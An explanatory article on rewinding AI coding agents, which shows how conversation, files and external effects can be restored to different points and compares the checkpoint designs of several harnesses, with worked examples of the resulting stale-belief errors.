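# When an AI agent's conversation and the world it acts on are rewound to different points

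## What does it mean to rewind an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by using tools to edit files, run commands and call online services. It may take dozens or hundreds of these steps to finish a task. Users can rewind many of these agents, which means going back to an earlier point in the work and having the agent continue from there. In some systems, the agent itself decides to go back. The saved state that a rewind returns to is called a checkpoint.

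Undoing a change in a word processor affects one document, but an agent's work affects several things, such as the conversation with the user, the files on the computer, a database and other people's mailboxes. No single mechanism stores them all, so a rewind can restore one to an earlier state and leave another unchanged. The agent then continues from a description of the world that is no longer accurate.

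### The agent loop

A language model turns text into more text and keeps nothing between requests. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains that the software around the model therefore has to store the conversation and resend all of it with each request. This software, called the harness, also runs the tools and offers the user commands such as rewind. The context is the text that the harness gives the model at a particular step: instructions, earlier messages, tool calls and their results.

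A step begins when the harness sends the context to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its result to the context, and sends the longer context back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. In Willison's example, the model requests the weather for San Francisco, the harness runs the lookup and adds "61°, Partly cloudy" to the context, and the model can then answer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which resends the whole history with each request. Each new prompt within a turn begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

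The context is therefore a log, and it grows at the end. A sample session in Anthropic's *Agent loop*, part of that company's documentation for its Claude models, shows what this involves. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests and three fail; it reads the code and the test file; it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. By the end the context contains two test results that contradict each other, and the model has to go by the later one. Harness builders do this on purpose. When the working directory changes in the middle of a Codex session, Bolin writes, the harness appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message standing, because reusing an unchanged beginning makes the next request cheaper. (When the context grows too long, harnesses do replace older messages with a summary.)

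The agent knows only what this log contains about its current task, plus whatever it looks up again. Training gives the model general knowledge, but not the current contents of a user's files. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent working on a small shop project read a configuration file that set the threshold for free shipping at 100. The threshold in the file then changed to 50 outside the agent's view. When asked whether an order of 60 qualified for free shipping, the agent said no. It relied on a stale belief, which is a statement in the context that was true when the harness recorded it but is now false. This was a single staged demonstration, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often. It didn't involve a rewind, but a rewind can produce the same situation.

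Some harnesses look up some of this information themselves. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the coding agent adds a note to the context when a file the model read earlier changes on disk. It also loads project instructions and saved memory at the start of a session, so the context can hold more than the conversation on the user's screen.

### Context, workspace and outside world

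After a rewind, the context $c$, the workspace $s$ and the outside world $W$ can be at different points in time. The workspace is the files and folders the agent works on. The outside world is everything else that the agent can affect and that no checkpoint restores, such as sent emails, payments and remote databases.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, a system that lets an agent rewind its own work, write the agent loop as three equations. In the first, the model $\pi$ generates a decision $u_t$ from the context at step $t$:

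$$u_t \sim \pi(c_t)$$

In the second, the tool carries out that decision on the workspace. The function $T$ gives the changed workspace together with an observation $o_{t+1}$, such as the output of a command:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = T(s_t, u_t)$$

In the third, the harness adds the decision and the observation to the context, an update written as $U$:

$$c_{t+1} = U(c_t, u_t, o_{t+1})$$

The model chooses its action from the context, so the first equation contains $c$ and no $s$. The action then acts on the workspace, which is why the second contains $s$ and no $c$. Only the observation connects the two. This connection works fairly well while a lone agent works forward without interruption, since the agent's own changes pass through the context as they happen. A rewind changes $c$ or $s$ from outside the loop, and no observation records the change unless the harness adds one.

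A checkpoint at step $t$ is the pair $(c_t, s_t)$. If the agent has reached step $t$ and someone rewinds to an earlier step $k$, three results are possible:

- a conversation-only rewind gives $(c_k, s_t)$: the context returns to the earlier point and the workspace stays as it is;
- a files-only rewind gives $(c_t, s_k)$: the workspace returns and the context stays;
- a joint rewind gives $(c_k, s_k)$: both return to the same point.

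In all three, $W$ stays as it is now. The messages and actions after step $k$ form the abandoned branch. Any change the agent made to the outside world along that branch is an external effect, and it remains after the rewind.

The harness can easily restore the context by cutting the log off at an earlier entry, but it can restore the workspace only if it copied the files before they changed. The context and the workspace also change at different rates. *AI Agent State Synchronization*, by a developer who signs as odysseus0, gives the example of a long planning discussion that changes no files and ends in a burst of edits. If the harness saved a version only when files changed, a user couldn't return to the middle of that discussion. So harnesses tend to store the conversation log and the file copies separately, which makes it possible for a user to restore one without the other.

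The pair $(c, s)$ is a simplification. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general model, in which an agent system has any number of components that change independently, such as the conversation, the file system, a running program, or a second agent that the first one has started. A checkpoint covers some set of these components, $K$, which fixes the recovery boundary between what the checkpoint restores and what it does not. When the system is rewound, the components in $K$ return to their recorded states. A component outside $K$ may keep its present state, restart, or be restored from some other source, and the outside world stays in the present. The agent can therefore resume in a situation whose parts date from several different moments. Wu and colleagues build a formal test of consistency on this model.

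The designer decides, within limits, what a rewind covers. AgentRewind restores the workspace's folder tree by reverting later edits, bringing back deleted files and removing new ones. Zhuang and colleagues state that it cannot undo network requests or calls to external services. Anthropic likewise writes that Claude Code cannot checkpoint actions on databases, online services or deployments (putting software into live use).

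### One change of price, three rewinds

Suppose a small shop keeps its tax rate in a file called `prices.py`. The owner asks the agent what the rate is, and the agent

(a) reads `prices.py`, which contains the line `TAX = 0.20`, and replies.

The owner then writes a second message, asking for a rate of 25% and for the follow-up work that goes with it. The agent

(b) changes the line to `TAX = 0.25` with its edit tool;

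(c) runs the tests, which pass;

(d) adds a column to a local database by a shell command, that is, a typed instruction to the operating system;

(e) emails a customer the new price.

Now the owner rewinds to the point just before (b), which we call $k$. We call the point after (e) $t$. The second message matters because some harnesses, such as Claude Code, make a checkpoint only when the user sends a message, while AgentRewind records one at each decision of the model.

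We also assume that the harness tracks only the changes that the agent makes with its edit tool. Claude Code's rewind menu offers all three kinds of rewind, but Anthropic says that its checkpoints don't cover files changed by shell commands. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar limit in OpenDev, a terminal agent whose basic undo log covers only file operations that go through the agent's own tools. OpenDev also keeps fuller snapshots.

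| Rewind to just before (b) | Context | `prices.py` | Database | Customer's mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation-only, $(c_k, s_t)$ | Ends after (a): the rate is 0.20. No record of (b) to (e) | `TAX = 0.25` | Has the new column | Has the email with the new price |
| Files-only, $(c_t, s_k)$ | Runs to (e): the edit to 0.25, the passing tests, the column, the email | `TAX = 0.20` | Has the new column | Has the email with the new price |
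| Joint, $(c_k, s_k)$ | Ends after (a): the rate is 0.20. No record of (b) to (e) | `TAX = 0.20` | Has the new column | Has the email with the new price |

After the conversation-only rewind, the agent's latest information about the file comes from its reading in step (a). If the owner asks for the rate again, the agent will answer 20% unless it opens the file or the harness warns it. The agent in the shipping example relied on the old threshold in the same way.

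Rewinding only the files produces the reverse error. The context still contains the reading of 0.20, which is true again, but it also contains the later edit to 0.25. An agent normally relies on the later entry in a log, which worked in the session with the failing tests but here leads it to the wrong figure. The tests did pass, but they ran on a version of the file that the rewind has removed, so their result isn't evidence about the version now on disk.

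Only the joint rewind makes the context match `prices.py`. The column and the email remain after it, but the context has no record of either, so nothing in the context would stop the agent from emailing the customer again.

The column and the email survive the rewind for different reasons. Restoring a folder can't recall a sent email. But if the database is a file in the project folder, it is part of the workspace, and a harness that copied the whole folder could have restored it. The label $s_k$ in the table therefore describes the state the rewind aims for, since this rewind returns `prices.py` to step $k$ but leaves the database at step $t$.

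Step (d) is ordinary behavior for an agent. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They found that more than 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands, mostly for file operations and version control with git. Some of those commands only list or display things, so the share that changes a file without the checkpoint recording it must be lower, but it is unlikely to be small in a long session.

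### Why people rewind

According to Anthropic, people usually rewind an agent to recover from a mistake, try a different approach from the same starting point, or free space in the context. Freeing space can also improve the agent's work. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that a model's performance falls as its context fills, and that after repeated corrections the context is "cluttered with failed approaches". The same guide recommends rewinding as a way to take risks, since the user can let the agent try something doubtful and go back if it fails.

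Users seem to have frequent reasons to rewind an agent, since they often object to what it has done. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced was kept in the versions users saved. These figures measure dissatisfaction, not how often users rewound the agent, and many of those users probably typed a correction and carried on.

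An agent cannot always repair damage with a later correction. Zhuang and colleagues report a case in which an agent had to fix a software library, generate a catalogue, and preserve six deliberately broken test files. It fixed the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that could only work forward made new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals, and it never completed the task. Starting over restored the files but discarded the library fix. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the catalogue step, kept the library fix, and completed the task. The harness had added a note about the wrong setting to the restored context. A note that deliberately carries information from the abandoned branch across the rewind is a rewind memory.

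That agent needed a joint rewind, but users can have good reasons to rewind only the conversation or only the files, which leaves the context and the workspace at different points in time. After an hour of failed attempts that ended in a working fix, a user may well want a conversation-only rewind, which keeps the code and drops the hour of talk. A user whose agent has learned a lot about a problem and then written bad code will want to restore the old files and keep the full conversation.

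## What do current rewind commands restore?

Wu and colleagues examined twelve systems and sorted them by whether a rewind mainly restores the framework's own records of the run, the project files, or the whole machine the agent works on. Among the systems that restore project files, some copy only the files that the agent's edit tool is about to change, while others copy the entire project folder.

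### Messages and progress without files

LangChain's LangGraph is a framework, a programming library for building agents. It represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are operations such as a model call or a tool call. It works in super-steps, each of which runs every node that is due, sometimes several in parallel. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that LangGraph makes a checkpoint at the end of each super-step. A chain of two nodes, A and then B, leaves four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, one after A and one after B.

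Each checkpoint contains the values accumulated so far (messages and intermediate results), the names of the nodes due to run next, the time, and a pointer to the previous checkpoint. If node A wrote a file, the checkpoint may contain the tool's reply confirming the write, but it has no copy of the file.

To go back, a developer picks an earlier checkpoint and restarts the graph from there. LangGraph skips the nodes before that point, because their results are already saved, and runs the later ones again. LangChain's *Use time travel* stresses that this repeats model calls and requests to online services, which may return something different. The developer can also change the saved values before restarting, which creates a new branch and leaves the original history intact.

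LangGraph limits the points a developer can return to. By default, it treats a nested graph as a single super-step, so a developer can't return to a point partway through it. In an optional faster mode, LangGraph saves only when the run ends or pauses for a person, so if the run crashes midway, there is no recent save to return to.

CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents that divide a job into tasks, saves checkpoints less often, by default each time an agent finishes a task. Developers can also have it save after every model call, which creates many more files. Each checkpoint contains the team's configuration, its memory, the original inputs and the output of each finished task. After a restore, CrewAI skips the finished tasks and gives their saved outputs to the remaining tasks.

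CrewAI rebuilds the team from the checkpoint file, which can store a guardrail (a check on a task's output) written as plain text but not one the developer wrote as a program function. CrewAI warns about the loss when it writes the checkpoint, but a developer who misses the warning will resume without that check.

Leaving files out of checkpoints makes more sense for crash recovery, one of the main purposes of both frameworks, than for deliberate rewinding. After a crash, the developer normally returns to the latest checkpoint, and the files written by finished tasks are still on disk and largely match the record. If the developer picks a checkpoint from ten steps ago, the files still include the changes made since then.

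### Copies of the files the agent edits

Claude Code has let users restore the code, the conversation or both since September 2025, when Anthropic announced the feature in *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously*. The harness makes a checkpoint at each user prompt and copies a file before the edit tool changes it. To restore the code, it writes the old contents back and deletes any files the edit tool has created since the checkpoint.

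Anthropic says the harness keeps the copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints of a session. In a session of 150 prompts, the user can't return the files to any of the first 50. The harness also deletes a session's copies about 30 days after it last saved one, unless the user has set a longer period. After that, an attempt to go back can fail with the message "No files were restored".

Claude Code doesn't track file changes made by shell commands, with one exception. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents on the same underlying software, excepts files that the edit tool had also changed in the main conversation. This is because the harness copies whole files, so restoring an old copy removes every later change to that file, whoever or whatever made it.

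Claude Code leaves out several other kinds of change:

- It usually doesn't restore edits by a subagent, a second agent that the main one starts for part of the job. The exception is a skill (a packaged set of instructions) that runs as a separate agent in the foreground, during the main agent's own turn. For the rest, Anthropic tells users to revert the edits with the version-control program Git.
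- It skips files that are really links to a file stored elsewhere. The package manager pnpm installs files this way, for example. The harness shows how many it skipped. Versions before 2.1.216 followed the links and overwrote or deleted what they led to.
- It doesn't normally record the user's own edits or those of another session, unless they fall in a file that the current session has also edited.

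These omissions also affect the menu, because Claude Code offers to restore code only if it recorded a file change after the chosen point. If the agent rewrote ten files with a script and never used its edit tool, the user can rewind the conversation but won't see an option to restore the files.

Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, also makes a checkpoint at each prompt and copies files when its built-in tools modify them. Restoring a checkpoint rewinds both the files and the conversation. Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind* lists the same gap for shell commands and another for MCP tools, which are outside tools that connect to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. If the user edits a file by hand after Kiro has copied it, a restore wipes out that edit.

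Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI, likewise reverts only the changes its edit tools made. Manual edits and changes from shell commands stay, according to Gemini CLI's *Rewind*. Unusually, a user can rewind the conversation past a point where the harness replaced old messages with a summary, because the harness rebuilds the history from stored session data.

GitHub has changed its approach for Copilot CLI, its own terminal agent. An older GitHub page describes a rewind that worked only inside a Git project and returned the entire workspace to its state at the chosen prompt. This took back the agent's shell changes, but it also took back the user's own edits and deleted every file created since. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that `/rewind` works without Git and preserves later edits. The harness now reverts only files that Copilot changed, and it skips a file if the present contents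 differ from what Copilot last wrote there. (The old warning about the entire workspace still stands on the page that describes the new behavior, so a reader can easily come away with the wrong idea.)

The new version also has size limits. According to GitHub, the harness doesn't copy files over 10 MB, and if more than 500 files change in one turn, it records none of that turn's file changes. GitHub doesn't list shell commands among the things a rewind can't restore, so it's unclear whether the new version covers them.

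### Copies of the whole project

Most harnesses that copy the whole project use Git, the tool most developers use to record versions of their code. These harnesses store their checkpoints in a second, hidden repository, usually called a shadow repository, so that the checkpoints don't clutter the project's own history.

Cline, an agent that runs inside a code editor, saves a checkpoint after each tool use, including shell commands. Cline's *Checkpoints* says that each one contains the complete state of the files, including those that the project's own Git repository doesn't track. Cline can therefore restore ten files rewritten by a script, since it doesn't need to know which tool made a change. Checkpoints take up storage and time, and Cline's documentation suggests turning them off in very large projects if they slow the agent down.

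A shadow repository doesn't always contain everything in the folder, though. The one kept by Roo Code, a similar agent, leaves out installed packages, build output, images and video, `.env` files (which often contain passwords), logs and database files. Most of these are large, private or easy to regenerate, but a database is often none of these things. If the shop in the earlier example kept its database as a file in the project folder, Roo Code would still not restore it.

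Conductor, a Mac application for running several coding agents side by side, saves three things at the start and end of each turn: the project's current commit (the latest version recorded in Git), the changes staged for the next commit, and all the files in the folder. It stores them under a private label in the project's repository. Conductor's *How we built checkpointing* explains that its developers rejected simpler methods because one of Git's built-in commands for setting work aside leaves out files that Git doesn't yet track, and a way around that would have briefly changed the user's files on disk at every turn.

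Conductor saves the folder as a whole, so its saves don't show who made each change. If two agents work in the same folder, a user can't undo one agent's changes and keep the other's.

Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, copies the project but restores it selectively. Checkpoints are off by default because, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, they take up storage and "most users never use /rollback". Once the user turns them on, Hermes makes a checkpoint before it writes a file or runs a shell command from a list of destructive ones, such as `rm`, which deletes files, and `sed -i`, which rewrites them. It makes at most one checkpoint per folder in each turn.

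By default it keeps 20 checkpoints per project and 500 MB in total, skips files over 10 MB, and removes a project's checkpoints after seven days without activity. It makes no checkpoints for an agent whose commands run in a container, an isolated environment with its own file system.

When a user runs `/rollback`, Hermes first saves the present state so the user can reverse the rollback. Then it restores the files and removes the latest turn of the conversation. To protect the user's own work, it skips any file whose contents don't match what Hermes last wrote with its file tools. As a result, it also skips a file that the agent changed with `sed -i`, treating the change as the user's edit, even though it made a checkpoint just before that command. With `--all`, Hermes restores everything, even if that overwrites the user's edits. It also does this without the flag if it has no record of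 any edits in the project.

In Hermes, `/rollback` removes at most one turn from the conversation, however old the checkpoint is. Suppose the agent edited files in each of three turns and the user restores the checkpoint from the first. All three sets of edits disappear, but Hermes removes only the third turn from the conversation. The context still describes the edits from the first two turns as if they were in place. A user can avoid this by removing all three turns with `/undo`, which affects only the conversation, before running `/rollback`. The rollback then removes no more turns, because the remaining ones ended before the checkpoint.

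### Copies of a running machine

Even a perfect copy of the project folder leaves out running programs. If the shop's website had loaded the new tax rate into memory when it started, restoring `prices.py` would change the file, but the website could keep charging 25% until someone restarted it.

E2B rents out sandboxes, which are isolated computers in the cloud where an agent can work. Its snapshots save a sandbox's files and memory, including running programs. The developer decides when to take a snapshot, since E2B doesn't take one at each step. E2B suggests taking one before something risky, such as a change to a database's structure. Taking a snapshot briefly pauses the sandbox and drops open connections to it.

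E2B restores a snapshot by starting a new sandbox from it, and the original keeps running with all its later changes. The developer therefore has to direct the agent to the new sandbox and shut down the old one if nobody needs it. The developer can also start many sandboxes from one snapshot to try several approaches at once.

A developer can ask for a smaller and faster snapshot that leaves out the memory. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* explains that a new machine created from this kind of snapshot starts up from its disk, and the programs that were running are gone.

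A snapshot of the machine includes the conversation only if the harness stores the conversation on that machine. If the harness runs elsewhere and only sends commands to the sandbox, the developer has to rewind the conversation separately. Restoring the sandbox then leaves the conversation unchanged, as a files-only rewind does, even though it restores far more than Claude Code or Cline does.

Replit, an online service for building and running applications, combines more of these parts than the other products. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint covers the project files, the agent's conversation context and connected databases. In the shop example, rolling back would remove the new column wherever the database was stored, provided it was connected to the project, but the email to the customer would still be in the mailbox.

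### What the user can choose

The table compares the choices as of late 2026. The last two columns show what happens to other changes when a user restores files.

| Product and command | Conversation only | Files only | Both | Agent's shell changes | User's own later edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `/rewind` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stay, except in files the edit tool also changed | Stay, except in files the edit tool also changed |
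| Claude Agent SDK, `rewindFiles` | No | Yes | No | As in Claude Code | As in Claude Code |
| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stay | Stay |
| Cline, Restore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go back | Go back |
| Kiro's editor, Restore, Fork and Revert | Yes, in a new chat | Latest turn only | Yes | Stay, except in files the edit tool also changed | Stay, except in files the edit tool also changed |
| Conductor, revert | No | No | Yes | Go back | Go back |
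| Copilot CLI, `/rewind` | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Stay |
| Hermes, `/undo` and `/rollback` | Yes | One file at a time | Conversation goes back one turn at most | Stay by default; go back with `--all` | Stay by default; go back with `--all` |

The `/rewind` command does different things in different products. In Kiro's terminal version, it starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and does not change any files. In Claude Code, it opens a menu that includes an option to restore code, so a user coming from Claude Code might expect Kiro's command to restore files too.

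The makers who let users restore the conversation and the code separately argue that either can go wrong without the other. Cline's advice covers bad code after a useful discussion and good code after a messy one. Gemini CLI's *Manage sessions and history* gives the second case as its reason for rewinding only the conversation.

The main argument for rewinding the conversation and files together is that the agent and its files then agree. Kiro restores the context along with the files "so the agent's understanding matches the restored file state". Vogel and Kiuna's *Never lose your way*, the November 2025 post that introduced the feature, focuses more on the developer, who would have to work out where the conversation had got to after reverting only the files. Kiro also restores a message that the user had typed but not yet sent.

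A third reason was that Conductor's developers wanted people to let agents run freely in a contained space. They argue that a button that resets 90% of the agent's work is very different from one that resets all of it. With the 90% button, the user still has to find the work that wasn't reset. Reverting in Conductor also permanently deletes the later messages, and Conductor's *Checkpoints* states that the agent will then have no knowledge of the deleted changes or conversation.

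None of these makers offers measurements, so their claims are design arguments rather than findings. The arguments also assume different things about users. Separate restoring works well if the user can tell which part went wrong and remembers that the two parts no longer match. Joint restoring requires less of the user but discards useful work whenever only one part was bad.

Kiro and Copilot CLI both started by rewinding the conversation and files together, and both now also let users rewind only the conversation. Kiro recommends this for trying a different prompt from the same starting point while keeping the code. But neither lets users return the files to any earlier checkpoint while keeping the whole conversation.

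### When "both" restores only part

A user who chooses to restore both the code and the conversation will probably expect a joint rewind, $(c_k, s_k)$. What actually happens depends on the snapshot. Let $s^{A}$ be the files that the harness copied and $s^{B}$ the ones that it missed. If the harness returns the conversation to step $k$, the result is

$$(c_k,\; s^{A}_k,\; s^{B}_t)$$

For the files in $s^{B}$, this is a conversation-only rewind.

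Conductor's developers give an example in which a user asks a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, for a new feature. The agent installs a package, generates a migration (a script that changes the structure of a database), writes some code and stages its changes in Git. Then the user rewinds to before the request. The code in `main.ts` goes back, but the agent's earlier changes are still staged. The migration script also remains, as does the new package's entry in the lockfile, which lists the exact packages a project uses. The agent has no memory of creating any of this, so it might well generate a second migration when the user asks again.

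Conductor sells a competing product, so it has a reason to pick an unflattering example. But Anthropic's own list of limitations supports most of the example, because package managers and code generators usually run as shell commands.

Protecting the user's edits can have the same effect. Suppose the shop's owner is using Copilot CLI. The agent changes the rate in `prices.py` from 20% to 25%, and the owner then corrects a spelling mistake in the same file. When the owner rewinds the conversation and the files to just before the rate change, the harness skips `prices.py` because its contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote. The rate stays at 25%, but the conversation returns to the point where the rate was 20%. GitHub could hardly have avoided this without overwriting the owner's correction or merging the two edits line by line.

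An old checkpoint can also turn a full rewind into a partial one. If Claude Code has already deleted the checkpoint's file copies, it can't restore any of the files. Anthropic doesn't say whether the conversation still goes back. If it does, a user who asked to rewind both gets only the conversation rewound.

Some of these gaps are easier to notice because the harness reports them. Copilot CLI names the files it skipped, Claude Code gives the number of links it skipped, and Hermes lists the user's edits that it kept. A harness can do this only for files it tracks. If it tracks only changes made with its own edit tool, it can't warn the user about a file that a script changed. Hermes partly avoids this problem when the user runs `/undo` by comparing the project with the checkpoint from around that time and listing the files that differ, though Nous Research describes the list as "best effort".

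The makers describe these notices as messages for the user. The model receives them only if the harness also adds them to the context or the user passes them on. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, the user "may need to inform the model that the files have changed" after reverting only the code.

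## What goes wrong when only the conversation goes back?

In the shop example, a conversation-only rewind produces the state $(c_k, s_t)$. The agent still has its old reading of `TAX = 0.20`, while `prices.py` now contains `TAX = 0.25`. The rewind has removed both the owner's request and the record of what the agent did in response. Gemini CLI warns users that after such a rewind the model "loses all memory" of the removed interactions.

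### Ignorance and stale beliefs

The agent now has two problems. The first is ignorance of changes that are missing from its context. For example, it doesn't know about the new database column, because it had never looked at the database before the point the owner returned to. The second is a stale belief about the tax rate.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* gives a formal definition that separates the two. Let $o_i$ be what the agent saw when it read a resource $R$ at step $i$, and let $\text{read}_j(R)$ be what it would see if it read $R$ again at a later step $j$. Then

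$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in c_j \;\text{ and }\; o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

The old reading must still be in the context, and it must differ from what a new reading would return. Both conditions hold for `prices.py`. The first fails for the database, because the context contains no reading of it that could be out of date.

The agent therefore doesn't know about any of the changes made on the abandoned branch, but it has stale beliefs only where those changes affected something it had looked at before the point the conversation returned to. That can include a folder listing as well as the contents of a file. If the agent had listed the project folder in step (a) and created a file later, the old list would be stale too.

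The definition covers only what tools returned. In the shop, the context also contains the agent's own reply that the rate is 20%, so the wrong figure appears twice.

The difference matters because an agent that lacks a fact has to look it up, while an agent with a stale belief seems to have the fact already. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* describes an experiment with 40 questions that each required facts from several documents. The researchers saved the documents as files, altered at least one of the necessary facts, and restored the original after the agent had read the altered version. The agent could open the file again before it answered, but nothing prompted it to.

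Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three got every question right when the researchers left the files unchanged. Many of GLM 5.2's wrong answers repeated the altered fact.

The agents in this experiment were in much the same position as the shop's agent, with an old reading of a file in the context and a different version on disk, although nobody had rewound anything. The researchers made every question depend on a fact that had changed, so the scores don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary work.

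### Four errors that follow

The simplest error is for the agent to repeat work it has already done. After a conversation-only rewind, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI both put the user's original prompt back in the input field. If the shop's owner resends it unchanged, the agent will start the job over. The database will probably reject a second column with the same name, but if the agent chooses another name, the shop will have two columns for the same thing. The agent may also email the customer again.

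The agent may also try to edit text that is no longer in the file. Many edit tools take the exact text to replace and the new text. The shop's agent would try to replace `TAX = 0.20`, and the tool would find no such line and return an error.

This error is common even without a rewind. In *edit tool*, a bug report about a coding agent, anandgupta42 counted 236 such failures in one day. According to the report, they happened because formatting programs changed files after the model had read them, and because models relied on text from before their own previous edits. A related report describes an agent that kept retrying after a stale reading and failed hundreds of times in a row.

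A failed edit at least gives the agent a sign that something is wrong. If the agent instead rewrites all of `prices.py` from memory, it may get no error, and the rate will go back to 20% though nobody asked for that.

An agent can also mistake its own work for someone else's. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a case in the forum thread *Agent chat rolls back to a stale snapshot after idle sleep*. The agent had worked for 14 minutes when the user clicked Stop. In that time it had built the software, restarted some containers, and run and checked a longer job. When the user sent the next message, the agent knew nothing about the 17 steps it had taken, though they were still on the screen. It found files from those steps and attributed them to the user.

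The same thing had happened to this user eight days earlier. The agent found a Git branch that it had pushed itself and reported, "I'm on a branch I didn't create". It concluded that the user or another session must be working there too, and continued reasoning from that assumption. The conclusion was reasonable given its context, because its log contained no command that would have created the branch.

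The user then examined Cursor's stored data and found that the request sent after Stop included the same list of 439 messages as before the 14 minutes of work. Cursor's staff hadn't replied to this analysis, but it is unusually detailed for a forum post, and the identical lists would explain why the agent had forgotten exactly the steps from those 14 minutes.

An agent that makes this mistake may also preserve its own errors. Suppose the shop's owner rewinds the conversation because 25% was wrong, and assumes that the file went back too. The agent opens `prices.py`, finds 0.25, and takes it for the owner's decision, so it has a reason to leave the wrong rate alone.

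The fourth error is to build on a faulty change the agent doesn't know about. Suppose that in step (b) the agent also changed how the shop rounds prices, and got it wrong. The owner doesn't notice, rewinds the conversation to free some space, and asks for a discount feature. The new code uses the faulty rounding, and some totals come out a cent too high. The agent will probably look for the mistake in the discount code first, because that is the only change in its context.

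Kiro's terminal `/rewind` command can lead to this error. One use Kiro suggests for it is when the agent made a wrong assumption three turns ago and has built on it since. The command leaves files alone, so the assumption disappears from the context while the code based on it stays in the project. Kiro tells users to revert the files with version control. Skipping that step can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. AgentRewind's fell from 87.8% to 43.9% when Zhuang and colleagues left the files unrestored.

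### How users get here without choosing it

A user who picks a conversation-only rewind from a menu at least knows that the files were not rewound. A user who asked to rewind both the conversation and the files, or who didn't ask for a rewind, may be wrong about the files in the same way as the agent. The user and the agent then both believe that the rate is 20%, and neither has a reason to check.

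In February 2026 a Cursor user reported that the option to discard all changes up to a checkpoint didn't revert the files. A staff member replied in *Keep / Undo buttons missing and “Discard to checkpoint” not reverting changes* that the cause was a fault in how the editor displayed diffs, the comparisons of old and new text. When a diff was missing, the buttons for keeping or undoing the change disappeared and returning to a checkpoint stopped working. A reply in another thread, *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, describes the result: "The chat looks reverted, but the files stay modified." Staff advised users to save a version in Git before each long session, but one person in the first thread had already lost code they wanted to keep.

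Cursor users reported the same problem both earlier and later. *Rollback to checkpoint stop working?* describes a chat that was cleared while the code stayed unchanged, in a version from July 2025. In *Revert no longer works*, about a version from June 2026, staff said they had merged a fix but not yet released it. Staff also called the problem a "confirmed bug" in *Revert changes not actually reverting*. The causes may have differed between versions. These forum threads show that the fault has recurred, but not how many rewinds it affects.

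In other cases the conversation goes back without anyone asking. The thread in which the agent mistook its own work for the user's opened with one such case. A user's Mac had gone to sleep for a few hours with a chat open. After it woke, the agent's context ended at an earlier phase of the work, although the agent had since changed about five source files, written two new modules and run the tests successfully. The only visible sign was a general error message. A Cursor staff member confirmed that the files were intact and only the context had gone back, and advised the user to start a new chat instead of clicking "Try again", because a retry might rerun commands that had already finished. The user followed the advice, so it isn't known whether a retry would have rerun them.

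*Agent chat loses context when conversationState snapshot is skipped* (May 2026) reports a similar problem in long Cursor sessions, where the agent carried on as if recent turns had never happened. In reply, staff agreed that users lose context this way but disputed the reporter's explanation. They attributed the problem partly to the summaries that replace older messages when the context fills up. The user who had clicked Stop argued that summaries couldn't explain their case, because the context was no more than 70% full, the logs showed no summary, and the agent had lost its newest messages while keeping the oldest.

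A rewind can also leave files unrestored when everything works as designed. For example, a harness that tracks only its own edit tool won't undo changes made through the shell. In Copilot CLI, GitHub says, only the conversation can go back if the user resumes a session that began before the product started tracking file changes. The menu then has no option to restore files, which may alert the user.

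### When it is the right choice

The best reason to rewind only the conversation is that the code is good but the conversation has become a mess. */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a Codex user's post on OpenAI's forum, attributes the mess to users who leave out information or start from a false premise, and to agents that open the wrong files or search outdated documentation. Correcting a mistake in a later message leaves the mistake in the context and adds more text about it, whereas rewinding removes it. The author wants OpenAI to bring back Codex's `/undo` command and objects to the suggestion that people can use Git instead, because Git cleans up the files but not the conversation. The post has no measurements, but its argument is sensible, and the makers of several agents recommend conversation-only rewinds for similar reasons.

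Cline also recommends the option for trying a different prompt while keeping the current code. This works if the user wants the second attempt to continue from the first. It works less well for comparing two prompts, another use Kiro lists. The second prompt starts with the files the first one produced, so it may look better or worse than it would have from the original files. For a fair comparison, the user has to restore the files separately before the second attempt.

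The rewind is harmless if the restored context contains no claims about anything that has changed. If the abandoned branch contained only discussion, the files are the same as before, so the result is the same as a joint rewind. If the agent wrote a new module in a folder it had never looked at, it won't know about the module or have false beliefs about it, and it can find the module by looking.

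Users can sometimes avoid a stale belief by rewinding the conversation further. If the shop's owner rewinds it to before step (a), the old reading of `prices.py` disappears from the context too. The agent then has to open the file to find the rate, and it will find 0.25.

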